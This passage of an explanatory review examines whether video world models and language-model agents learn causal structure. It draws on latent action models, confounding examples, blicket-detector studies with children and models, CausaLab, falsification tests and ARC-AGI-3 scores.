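The Genie models go further and learn controls without any action labels. The original, described in *Genie* (2024), has 11 billion parameters and learned from unlabelled internet videos. Given a picture or sketch, it generates a world in which a user can act frame by frame. The more recent Genie 3 generates more varied scenes, but Hafner and colleagues could not compare it with Dreamer 4 because it accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. They also wrote in September 2025 that models like Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of objects.

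Genie infers the missing actions with a *latent action model*, which has two parts that learn together:

1. An encoder looks at two neighbouring frames, o and o′, and produces a short code, z.
2. A decoder uses the first frame and the code to predict the second frame.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the difference between the prediction and the real frame.

The code should be too short to contain the whole second frame, so it has to contain what the decoder can't predict from the first. In a simple video game, this is mostly which button the player pressed. A small labelled dataset can then link the codes to real actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes this procedure for training robots and other agents.

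Training only makes the code a good summary of what changed. If the agent caused the change, the code may represent an action. Otherwise, it may represent a passing car or a gust of wind. This becomes a causal problem when someone uses the code as a control. Choosing a code and having the decoder predict the next frame looks like an intervention, but the code may not correspond to an action.

Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television that changes channel half the time. Perhaps an unseen viewer presses a button on the remote control half the time and it always works, or perhaps the television is broken and the button does nothing. Schur proved that, in general, no amount of video of a single person's behaviour can settle such questions.

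Recording several people can help, because if the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others and their televisions are the same, the viewers must be responsible for the difference. Schur proved that the effects of each hidden action can be identified if behaviour varies enough, and that a few labels then show which action is which. When there are only two actions, such as pressing a button or not, the data must include someone who always presses it and someone who never does. Otherwise, if the channel changes 50 percent of the time for one viewer and 10 percent for another, the button might always work, or it might work half the time and both viewers might press it twice as often. The proof also assumes that the viewers differ only in their actions and that nothing off screen affects both the viewer and the television.

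### When the code captures the wrong change

A short code keeps the changes that matter most for predicting the next frame. Suppose a hand moves 1 centimetre left or right at random while a person in the background moves 2 centimetres left or right, and the code can hold only one number. The average squared error is 4 if the code records only the hand and 1 if it records only the person, so training will produce a code that records the person and leaves out the hand.

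Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* that, in models built from linear equations, the code captures whatever varies most, regardless of who caused it. Small random noise spread evenly over the image did little harm in their simulations, but organised movement by others did harm once it varied more than the agent's own effects. They also found that if an expert demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the decoder can predict the result from the first frame, so the code doesn't need to include the action. More random behaviour makes the actions easier to recover.

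In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic networks on four simulated bodies learning to run, walk or hop. When they added moving background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour, a standard latent action model learned poor codes. Changes to the model's design made the codes eight times better at predicting the true actions, but agents trained on them still performed poorly.

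Labels helped much more when the researchers used them while the model was learning its codes, rather than only afterwards. With labels for about 2.5 percent of the data, average performance rose 4.2-fold, to 44 percent of what an imitator achieved with all the labels. In the linear simulations of Zhang and colleagues, labels for 1 percent were enough. But when Nikulin and colleagues trained the codes on three of the bodies and used labels only from the fourth, the agents did no better than imitators trained on those labels alone. This is a serious limitation because much of the interest in video comes from the hope that robots can learn by watching people.

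Image segmentation is another way to show the model whose movements matter. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses an image model to find the agent's outline and has the latent action model concentrate on that part of the picture. This recovered codes close to the true actions despite distracting backgrounds and without any action labels, though someone still had to decide which object was the agent.

A code that includes the action can also include other things. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, tested this with pairs of videos in which different-looking robots make the same movement. They gave the encoder the first frame from one video and the second frame from the other. If the code had contained only the movement, the decoder would have shown the first robot in its new position. Instead, its prediction looked more like the second robot, so the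 code had carried over part of that robot's appearance.

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with ordinary internet videos. When the researchers joined two unrelated clips, their models' prediction error at least doubled at the cut, so the codes could not have contained whole frames. Applying the code for a man walking left to a video of a flying ball also made the ball move left. But the codes described movement at a place in the picture more than what a particular agent did. When the researchers applied a walking code to a video of two people, only the person nearest to the original walker's position moved.

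Some codes also represented a person entering the room. Such codes are useful for prediction, but a robot can't choose to make someone walk in. Garrido and colleagues therefore trained a small network on labelled robot data to translate the robot's actions into codes, without changing the video model. On a task that required moving an arm to a given position, their system planned about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC. More training video improved its predictions of other videos but had no clear effect on planning. The researchers suggest that tasks this simple may not show the benefit of more video.

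### A pedestrian and an unseen traffic light

Labels identify which actions the agent took, but they don't remove confounding. Suppose a camera films a pedestrian at a crossing and the approaching cars, but not the traffic light. The light is red for cars half the time. The cars always stop when it is red and never stop when it is green, whatever the pedestrian does. The pedestrian steps out 90 percent of the time when the light is red for cars and 10 percent of the time when it is green.

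| Pedestrian's action | Cars stop in the video | Cars stop if someone else chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Steps out | 90% | 50% |
| Waits | 10% | 50% |

If the code records only whether the pedestrian steps out, the decoder will learn that stepping out makes the cars stop. A robot that relied on the model would predict that it could stop traffic by walking into the road. If the code can also record what the cars do, one code will mean "step out and the cars stop", and a user could choose it as though the pedestrian also controlled the cars.

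Labelling every step in the video perfectly would not change these numbers. Lee and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes the filmed agent's actions don't depend on outside factors such as the light.

Trials in which a robot chooses its actions at random could correct the mistake, but only if they change the part of the model that predicts what the cars do. V-JEPA 2-AC learned the effects of actions from robot data alone, so random trials could teach it the 50 percent figure. In Garrido and colleagues' system, the robot data trained only the translation from actions to codes. If the robot's step is translated into the pedestrian's code, the video model will still predict that the cars stop.

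In practice, video often contains more clues. If the cars start slowing before the pedestrian moves, a model that sees several earlier frames can use that instead. Robot operators usually respond to things the camera also sees, which may be why models trained on their recordings work as well as they do in tabletop tasks. The risk is greater in places like streets and homes, where people often respond to things the camera doesn't see.

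### Actions that nobody recorded

Researchers usually test world models on recordings held out of training. A model that ignores its action input can still do well on these tests, because the scene often indicates the action. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) checks for this by shuffling the actions between recordings, and classifies a model as ignoring them if its prediction error rises by less than 10 percent.

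This test shows whether actions affect a model's predictions, but not whether the predicted effects are correct. The model of the crossing would pass easily, even though the pedestrian has no effect on the cars. Its average squared error in predicting whether the cars stop is 0.09 with the recorded actions and 0.41 with shuffled ones.

A planner needs a model that can tell the results of different actions apart. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, trained a model so that the action could be recovered from the change it predicted. On a simulated task with a robot arm and cubes, the success rate from difficult starting positions rose from 3.7 to 52.0 percent. Across the models they compared, those with lower prediction error on recorded actions did not reliably succeed more often. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*,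 found that a measure of how well a model separates the results of different actions closely tracked its planning success, though they compared only five types of model.

Robot recordings are also biased because most show successful attempts. A model may learn to predict that an object rises whenever a gripper closes and rises, even if the gripper missed it. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by making 160 changes, across 54 tasks, to where the arm ended up in recorded movements. Three people then looked for impossible results in the predicted videos.

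Before its final stage of training, DreamTrue had a higher overall video-quality score on recorded actions than any of the four other robot models tested. But 48 percent of its videos of the altered actions showed objects interacting in impossible ways. The final stage rewarded videos that a second model, trained on human judgements, rated as free of such errors. This reduced the rate to 6 percent and hardly changed the quality score on recorded actions. The best of the other models, GE-Sim 2.0, had a rate of 7.5 percent, which is only two more videos out of 160. DreamTrue also came first in the world-model part of the 2026 AgiBot World Challenge, a robotics competition.

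The improvement is large, but the judges had no recording of what the altered movement would really have done, so they could only say whether a video looked possible. If a gripper closes near the edge of a cup, a successful grasp and a miss may both look realistic, and a model could satisfy the judges while predicting the wrong one. Human labels also supplied the knowledge that objects don't rise by themselves.

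A stronger test would run a random sample of the altered movements on a real robot and compare the results with the predictions. The trials of V-JEPA 2-AC come closer to this, because the robot acted on the model's predictions. But it carried out only the movements that the planner selected, so the trials provide little evidence about whether the model correctly predicted the effects of the rejected ones.

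## Are language models cultural technologies rather than causal learners?

Language models learn mostly from what people wrote, much as video models learn mostly from what people did in front of a camera. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues conclude that language models pass on knowledge but don't discover it. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) call them *cultural technologies*, like writing, print and libraries, because they give people access to what others have found out. Children learn from others too, but they also explore, and they change their minds when the results surprise them.

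Transmission can copy a belief or a skill whether or not it fits the world. For example, children sometimes copy every step of a demonstration, including steps that have no effect. A child who does this won't know which steps to change if the task changes. Seeking the truth means testing beliefs against the world, and Yiu and colleagues argue that language models' training includes no such testing. But they place reinforcement learning and robotics closer to truth-seeking, so they partly agree with the reply to Pearl that acting on the world could supply something that text lacks.

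### A description and a prediction

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A language model summarises what many people have written, much as a market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and describes language models as a new form of information retrieval.

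This view describes language models as containing knowledge that people produced and that others use the models to access, and it predicts that the models won't be causal learners. The description is hard to dispute, at least for the first phase of training. But where a system's knowledge came from doesn't settle what the system can do with it. For example, someone who learned chemistry entirely from books can still run an experiment.

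If language models are cultural technologies, more text and computing power should not produce a system that makes discoveries. Farrell and colleagues write that scaling "won't change" the difference between large models and intelligent agents. In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi give one reason to expect this. Training a statistical model to do well on average improves its performance in common situations at the expense of rare ones, so it may do badly on something new. Yiu and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that machines "may need more than" language and images. Farrell and colleagues also allow that an artificial system could in principle seek the truth, since human brains do, though they thought existing systems were very far from doing so.

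Experiments can test the prediction, but they can do little to refute the description of language models as cultural technologies, because a model that made a discovery every week could still be used mostly to pass on what others had written.

### The blicket detector

Psychologists use a *blicket detector* to study how children find causes. The detector is a box that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top. The child has to work out which objects are blickets. The name is invented and the box is unfamiliar, so nobody can solve the problem by remembering what they have heard about similar machines.

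The box can follow a *disjunctive* rule, where any one blicket lights it, or a *conjunctive* rule, where it takes two. Suppose there are three objects, and A and B are the blickets.

| Objects on the box | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | on | off |
| C | off | off |
| A and B | on | on |
| A and C | on | off |
| A, B and C | on | on |

A belief about which kind of rule applies is an *overhypothesis*. It helps a learner decide what to test, because someone who thinks the box needs two blickets will stop trying objects one at a time.

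In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five explore a virtual detector on their own. The children first watched a video of two other detectors. Some saw that one detector was disjunctive and the other conjunctive, while the rest saw a video that fitted either rule. All the children then got a new detector with three new objects and could play for as long as they liked.

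On average, the children lit the box within 25 seconds but went on exploring for about three minutes, so they were evidently interested in more than making it light up. Among those who had seen both rules, 71 percent ran enough tests to determine which objects were blickets, compared with 32 percent of the others. In every group, the children were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, though they made many mistakes.

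An ideal learner would need far fewer tests than the children did. Three objects allow seven disjunctive and four conjunctive arrangements, and if all eleven are equally likely, the best strategy finds the right one in 3.55 tests on average. The children averaged between 9 and 15 tests, depending on the group, and many still missed the combinations that mattered. But the ideal learner knows from the start that only these eleven arrangements are possible. About two thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and some tried the box with nothing on it, which is sensible for someone who doesn't know what kind of machine it is.

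Yiu and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the children "discovered their structure". Many children didn't collect enough evidence to do so, and the researchers didn't ask them to choose between the two rules. Earlier studies had found that children can infer either rule when an experimenter supplies the evidence. The video also complicates the contrast between exploring and learning from others, because children explored much more effectively after someone had shown them what to look for.

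### Early tests of machines

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, tested several kinds of AI system on the same problem. Reinforcement learning agents could test any number of combinations before a quiz on the three objects. They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong one, so the maximum score was 3 and guessing would average about 0.

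After up to three million steps of practice, the better agents did well on arrangements from their training but poorly on held-out ones. The agents could soon tell whether a new box was disjunctive or conjunctive, but not which objects were blickets. The researchers concluded that the agents had mostly memorised the training cases, and cautioned that the agents had only a handful of cases to learn from. The small number of cases seems important, since the agents of Dasgupta and colleagues trained on a much wider range of causal systems and succeeded on new ones.

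The transformer scored higher when the player in its training records had explored more. Trained on random play, it scored 0.16, because the random player often started the quiz after only a step or two. When the researchers made the player test combinations for 15 steps before the quiz, the transformer scored 2.37. A simpler imitator that copied actions without remembering earlier results never scored above 0.22.

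The language models GPT-3 and PaLM read descriptions of the detectors and of tests on the new box. Three of six answers were completely right when the descriptions of the first two boxes revealed both rules, and one of six was when they didn't. Twelve answers from 2022 models are very little evidence about current systems. The models also couldn't choose tests, so the study compared children who explored with models that read. More recent studies let language models operate the detector themselves. One of these, *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), changed the rule partway through.

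### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues' other main experiment was about tools. Suppose someone wants to draw a circle without a compass, and has a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom and a stove. People associate the ruler most closely with a compass, but tracing the teapot would work. The researchers asked some people which object goes best with the usual tool, and treated this as a test of imitation. They asked others which object would do the job, as a test of innovation. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults, and the language models answered the same questions in text.

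| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes best | Chose the object that works when asked to do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing would give 33 percent. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for tool innovation. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, interpreted the same numbers differently. Nobody concluded that children can't innovate, even though the gap between children and adults was 10.5 points, larger than the 9.3 points between GPT-4 and the children.

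Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, each with two misleading associated objects instead of one. For example, a person without a hammer could use a saucepan, but the options also included a screwdriver and a saw. GPT-4o scored 86.0 percent when prompted to evaluate each object before choosing, close to the adults' 88.2 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 52.3 percent with the same kind of prompt. In a harder version with nine objects, where GPT-4o wasn't prompted to evaluate each one separately, it scored 71.0 percent and adults scored 79.1 percent.

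In the first round of tests, both GPT models failed a problem that 80 percent of people solved. The task was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, and the correct answer was a ruler. The models usually chose a peeler, and their responses included the objection that a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that how well a ruler cuts soft food may be difficult to learn without handling such objects.

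Scores were much lower on a harder test. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten language models could choose both the right object and the right part of it to use. On average, they chose the right object 51 percent of the time, and the right object and part 19 percent of the time. But GPT-5.2, which generated the tasks and their answers, scored only 18 percent. The official answer may therefore often be one of several reasonable ones, and testing people on the same tasks would help to show how often.

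The results from 2025 suggest that language models can find new uses for familiar objects, but none of these tests requires a new discovery about the world. Many people have written that saucepans are hard and heavy, so a model only needs to recognize that these properties matter for driving in a nail. That takes causal reasoning, but about causes that people had already found.

### Learning from others and from the world

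People also learn about most causes from what others tell them. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have ever run a study of it, and Yiu and colleagues note that children begin by accepting what others tell them and revise it only when other evidence directly contradicts it. A belief can therefore be causal knowledge even if it came from someone else. A defender of the cultural view can answer that somebody had to do the original study, and that if everyone only repeated what they had heard, nobody would learn anything new or correct an old mistake. A society does need some members to make discoveries, but it doesn't follow that each member must either only pass on knowledge or only discover it.

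Language models can both invent something new and pass it on. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raised the question of whether they could produce new solutions and "lock in" those solutions so that later learners could build on them. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of language-model agents developed new languages, which new agents then learned. Only sufficiently strong models could develop a language, but weaker models could learn one from them. However, a language works as long as its speakers agree on it, while a causal claim can be wrong even when everyone agrees. Inventing a language is therefore easier to do without testing anything against the world than learning causes is.

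The comparison with a library also fails for a language model that can experiment. A model connected to the blicket detector can put two objects on it, see that the light stays off and try another pair, while a library can only contain a description of the detector. The cultural view may still describe how such a model acquired its general knowledge, but the results of its own tests are new interventional data. We can't tell from its training on text whether it chooses good tests and draws the right conclusions.

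### New discoveries

Yiu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models "are not innovators themselves". But *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that AI methods that generate and score large numbers of candidate solutions have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These methods relied on scoring to pick out the good candidates, so the results don't show that predicting text is enough for discovery.

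These results are also not evidence about learning causes. Nobody can intervene on a number, and everything needed to prove a bound follows from the axioms. The difficulty is finding the solution, whereas in the two-coin example the records didn't contain the answer. Zitnik also notes that in mathematics and programming, a system can check many candidate solutions with almost no time or expense, while in biology each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

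Anthropic's main claim to a biological discovery in 2026 also involved no experiments. In September, the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported that the new system's function was still unknown in October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team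 could not see them.

Even if the finding was fully independent, it came from observational data. A database can show that certain genes tend to occur together, but to find out what the enzyme does, someone will probably have to remove it from a cell or add it to one and see what changes.

Physical experiments are more relevant to the question. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. Its researchers added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. The combined system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results with little human help, and according to Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026), it also runs the experiments. This goes well beyond retrieving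 information, but it is the work of the whole system, and the language models are only one part. Zitnik, surveying the field a month earlier, wrote that laboratories had confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis was "still often anecdotal".

A laboratory system can also get good results without learning much about causes. Suppose an AI system looks for the broth in which yeast grows fastest, and the best one it finds contains two additives. It has learned what this broth does, but if it never tried either additive alone, it can't tell whether the yeast needs both or whether one does nothing. Its goal doesn't require it to find out as long as the yeast keeps growing. Kosoy and colleagues noticed the same problem with the blicket detector, where an agent rewarded only for lighting the box could put every object on it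 each time.

A system that tests hypotheses has a reason to try each additive separately. The Chalmers system appears to do this kind of testing, since its task was to answer questions about yeast rather than to find the best broth. Researchers could check what such a system has learned by having it predict the result of an experiment that has never been done, such as leaving out one additive, and then running the experiment. An optimiser that had only its best recipe would have no basis for the prediction, and a model that relied on published results would have no way to confirm that they applied.

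## Do language-model agents find causal structure when they can experiment?

Language-model agents can find much of the causal structure of small artificial systems by experimenting, but they often stop too early or reach conclusions that their own results contradict. The clearest evidence comes from tests in which researchers invent the system, so they know its true causes and the agent can't have read about them. Most of these tests used models that have since been surpassed, and newer models that have taken the same kind of test have usually scored much higher.

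### Two crystals

In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated laboratory that draws a new causal model for every episode. Each crystal in the laboratory has a resonance frequency and properties such as temperature and radiation. The agent receives some records of earlier measurements. It can then change the properties of one crystal, one at a time, up to a fixed number of times. It must then predict the frequency of a second crystal, whose properties it can see. At every step, it writes down the arrows it believes are in the causal graph and its current equation for frequency.

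In most of the tests, each property equals a base value plus a weighted sum of its direct causes, without noise. An intervention changes the base value but not the influence of the causes. If temperature is its base value plus twice the radiation, and radiation is 10, setting the base value to 50 gives a temperature of 70, whereas do(temperature=50) would give 50. Such interventions still show what temperature affects.

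They can also separate direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose a crystal's only two properties are radiation and temperature. Raising the base value of radiation by 10 raises temperature by 20 and frequency by 60, and raising the base value of temperature by 10 raises frequency by 30. The 20-degree rise in temperature accounts for the whole rise of 60 in frequency, so radiation affects frequency only through temperature. If there are five properties and the agent can set them all, one initial measurement and one change to each property are enough to work out every arrow in the causal graph, provided frequency affects none of the properties. The agents had up to 20 interventions for graphs of this size.

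The score for the graph, F1, combines precision P, the share of the listed arrows that are real, with recall R, the share of the real arrows that the agent listed:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that lists three correct arrows from a graph of nine has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. The table gives average results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, on six-variable graphs.

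| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 records and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that correct predictions often don't reflect discovery of the mechanism. But with records alone, the agent's graph contained only real arrows, including every arrow into frequency. It left out arrows between the other properties, which the agent didn't need because it could read the second crystal's properties and put them into the equation for frequency. The agent would need those arrows to predict how frequency changes when someone changes one property and others change as a result, but the test doesn't include this.

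With five records and no interventions, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.47. Adding 20 interventions raised it to 0.80, which is good evidence that the model learned causal structure by acting. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent, but with 50 graphs this is a difference of only five episodes.

The low graph scores from interventions alone are harder to interpret. On graphs with four variables, GPT-5.2 got at least 98 percent of its predictions right from interventions alone, yet the equations it wrote had few of the right weights. It is unlikely to have predicted so well without knowing the equation, so its written hypotheses probably left out much of what it had worked out. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents need observations first, to narrow down the possible models. That explanation fits the smaller GPT-5-mini better than GPT-5.2. With four variables, GPT-5-mini was right 32 to 46 percent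 of the time from interventions alone, compared with 60 to 74 percent from observations alone.

Even GPT-5.2 did worse on larger graphs. In the main tests, which combined two records with interventions, its accuracy fell from 100 percent with three variables to 64 percent with seven, and its F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.75. GPT-5.2 is older than the leading models of November 2026, so these scores may understate what agents can do now.

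### Stopping too soon

GPT-5-mini left about half of its interventions unused whether it succeeded or failed, so unused interventions don't explain the failures by themselves. In the successful runs, its final hypothesis mostly agreed with the data it had collected, while in the failed runs it contradicted some of that data. When Yang and colleagues made the agent check its hypothesis against its data before answering, accuracy on four-variable graphs rose from 48 to 60 percent, or six more correct answers out of 50.

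Hidden influences made the task harder. In some versions, an unseen disturbance changed after every intervention and shifted some of the variables, so the agent's action didn't cause every change. GPT-5-mini's F1 on four variables fell from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70. When the disturbance could affect frequency, accuracy fell from 48 percent to between 26 and 40 percent. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test agents in games with hidden confounders, measurement error and selection bias, which arises when the way cases enter the data creates misleading correlations. They point out that earlier benchmarks for AI scientists didn't explicitly include these problems, which are common in real research.

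### Rules that need two objects

The blicket detector from the previous section, a box that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it, is a simpler test of the same abilities. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned it into a text game with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. Agents had up to 32 steps to experiment and then had to say which objects were blickets.

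The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, generally did worse when the box needed both blickets than when either was enough. The rule that needs both isn't harder in itself, since a program that always chose the most informative test solved both versions every time, in a similar number of steps. When the evidence was ambiguous, most of the models tended to assume that one object was enough, even after examples that pointed to the other rule. Adults have the same bias, but four-year-olds followed the examples.

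An agent can fail by choosing poor tests or by misreading the results. To separate the two, the researchers gave the models results from tests chosen by the ideal program. On the harder rule, every model did better with these results than with results from tests GPT-4o chose, so poor test choices were part of the problem. But although the ideal program's results left just one possible answer, only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score.

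With eight objects, there are 512 possible combinations of which objects are blickets and which rule applies, and a model that follows its usual assumptions may never consider the right one. GX-Chen and colleagues have the model list distinct explanations, which their method treats as equally likely at first. The model then chooses tests to eliminate as many as possible. They report that this significantly reduced the bias. The method resembles A-CBO, described earlier, except that the answers come from the box instead of a language model.

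In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Precup and colleagues tested six models, most of them newer, on a similar task with four objects. To succeed, the agent had to identify the blickets and the rule.

| | Both blickets needed | Either blicket enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
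| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

Every model still did worse on the harder rule, but for GPT-5 the gap was only two trials. GPT-5 also succeeded more often than the average adult on that rule, and its successful trials took about as many tests (10.4 compared with 11.2). Precup and colleagues write that models still lag behind the best human explorers, but they defined the best explorers as people with perfect accuracy, so no model could have been more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since solved both ordinary rules every time in experiments by Alderete and colleagues.

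### Looking for confirmation

An agent may also waste experiments by choosing ones that it expects to confirm its guess. In a study by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and proposed other triples to find out what it was. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two might try 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but only because the real rule is that the numbers must increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake, because it also gets a yes even though the numbers don't go up by two.

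Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models 80 puzzles of this kind, with up to 45 tests per puzzle. Models that more often tried triples their current guess ruled out found more of the rules. The researchers then tried two prompts. One told the model to make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect. The other told it to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fitted and one for the rest.

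For the six models that reasoned in writing before answering, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. The other five averaged 19 percent without a prompt, 25 percent with the first and 13 percent with the second. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also old now, improved from 73 to 78 percent with either prompt.

Confirmation bias only partly explains the failures. When Qwen3-32B could reason first, it solved 41 percent of the puzzles instead of 33 percent, even though a smaller share of its tests went against its guess. Finding a rule for numbers also isn't causal learning, because none of the numbers affects another. But when Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave as the prompts had told them to, the models showed less confirmation bias and succeeded more often on the blicket test too.

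### When the rule changes

Alderete and colleagues, all affiliated with the company Amigo AI, changed the blicket detector's rule without warning. At first, objects A and B together lit the box. After a few successes, the box needed C, D and E together. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without two kinds of support. One was a four-stage plan: trying single objects, trying combinations, reviewing the evidence and verifying the answer. The other was a smaller model that checked for a rule that had stopped working and prompted the agent to investigate.

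| | Correct overall | Answered just as the rule changed | Correct after seeing new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 35 of 50 | 7 | 22 of 30 |
| Plan | 34 of 50 | 14 | 31 of 33 |
| Plan and monitor | 45 of 50 | 3 | 41 of 43 |

In the remaining episodes, the agent answered correctly before the rule changed. The plan helped the agent find the new rule, but the agent also answered more often at the moment of the change, before seeing any sign that the rule had changed. The monitor mostly prevented this.

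The designers supplied the new hypothesis themselves, because the monitor's message said that the rule appeared to have changed. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that their system selects from revisions written in advance. The agent without support is more informative. Its instructions didn't mention that rules could change, yet it found the new rule in 22 of the 30 episodes in which it saw the evidence. This counts against their claim that current agents cannot revise their hypotheses in this way.

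When the right objects lit the box only 70 percent of the time, neither kind of support helped, and all three versions scored between 73 and 77 percent. The monitor often detected the randomness, but the agent had no systematic way of weighing repeated results. This weakness matters because most real experiments are noisy.

### Chosen and supplied experiments

An ideal learner learns just as much from an experiment someone else chose, as long as the record is complete and the choice depended only on what the record contains. Language models may still learn more from their own tests. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, had models work out how hidden systems behaved. The models made poor use of passive records and improved when they could choose interventions, though they remained worse than Bayesian inference, which updates the probability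 of every hypothesis after each result. The data a model collected mainly helped that model and not others. One possible reason is that a test's usefulness depends on what the learner already suspects, so a test that distinguishes between causes A and B does little for a learner considering C.

Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini's own interventions with a series selected to leave few causal graphs possible. With four variables, its accuracy rose from 48 to 90 percent, while its F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.73. With six, accuracy rose from 24 to 44 percent and F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.57. They conclude that supplied interventions don't replace an agent's own choices, but the gains in accuracy are large, while the falls in F1 are small and each graph had only one run. The models that GX-Chen and colleagues tested also did better with the ideal program's tests than with GPT-4o's. For models that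 choose poorly, the quality of the tests seems to matter more than who chose them.

People can gain a lot from choosing their own tests. In the study by Precup and colleagues, some adults experimented with the box while others watched the same tests and results. On the rule that needed both blickets, 69 percent of the experimenters identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of the observers. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of other people's tests, and only 12 percent succeeded. The researchers tested the language models only on experiments the models chose themselves, so the study can't show whether models gain in the same way.

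### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to act to discover how each game works and what its goal is, and an agent's score depends on how efficiently it uses its actions compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, people could solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1 percent.

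By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

These scores are strong evidence that current agents can learn what their actions do in an unfamiliar environment. The scoring leaves little room for trying everything, so an agent has to generalise from a few examples. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an earlier preview of the benchmark allowed up to 96,000 steps per game and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could have made progress in that preview by recording the result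 of every action it tried.

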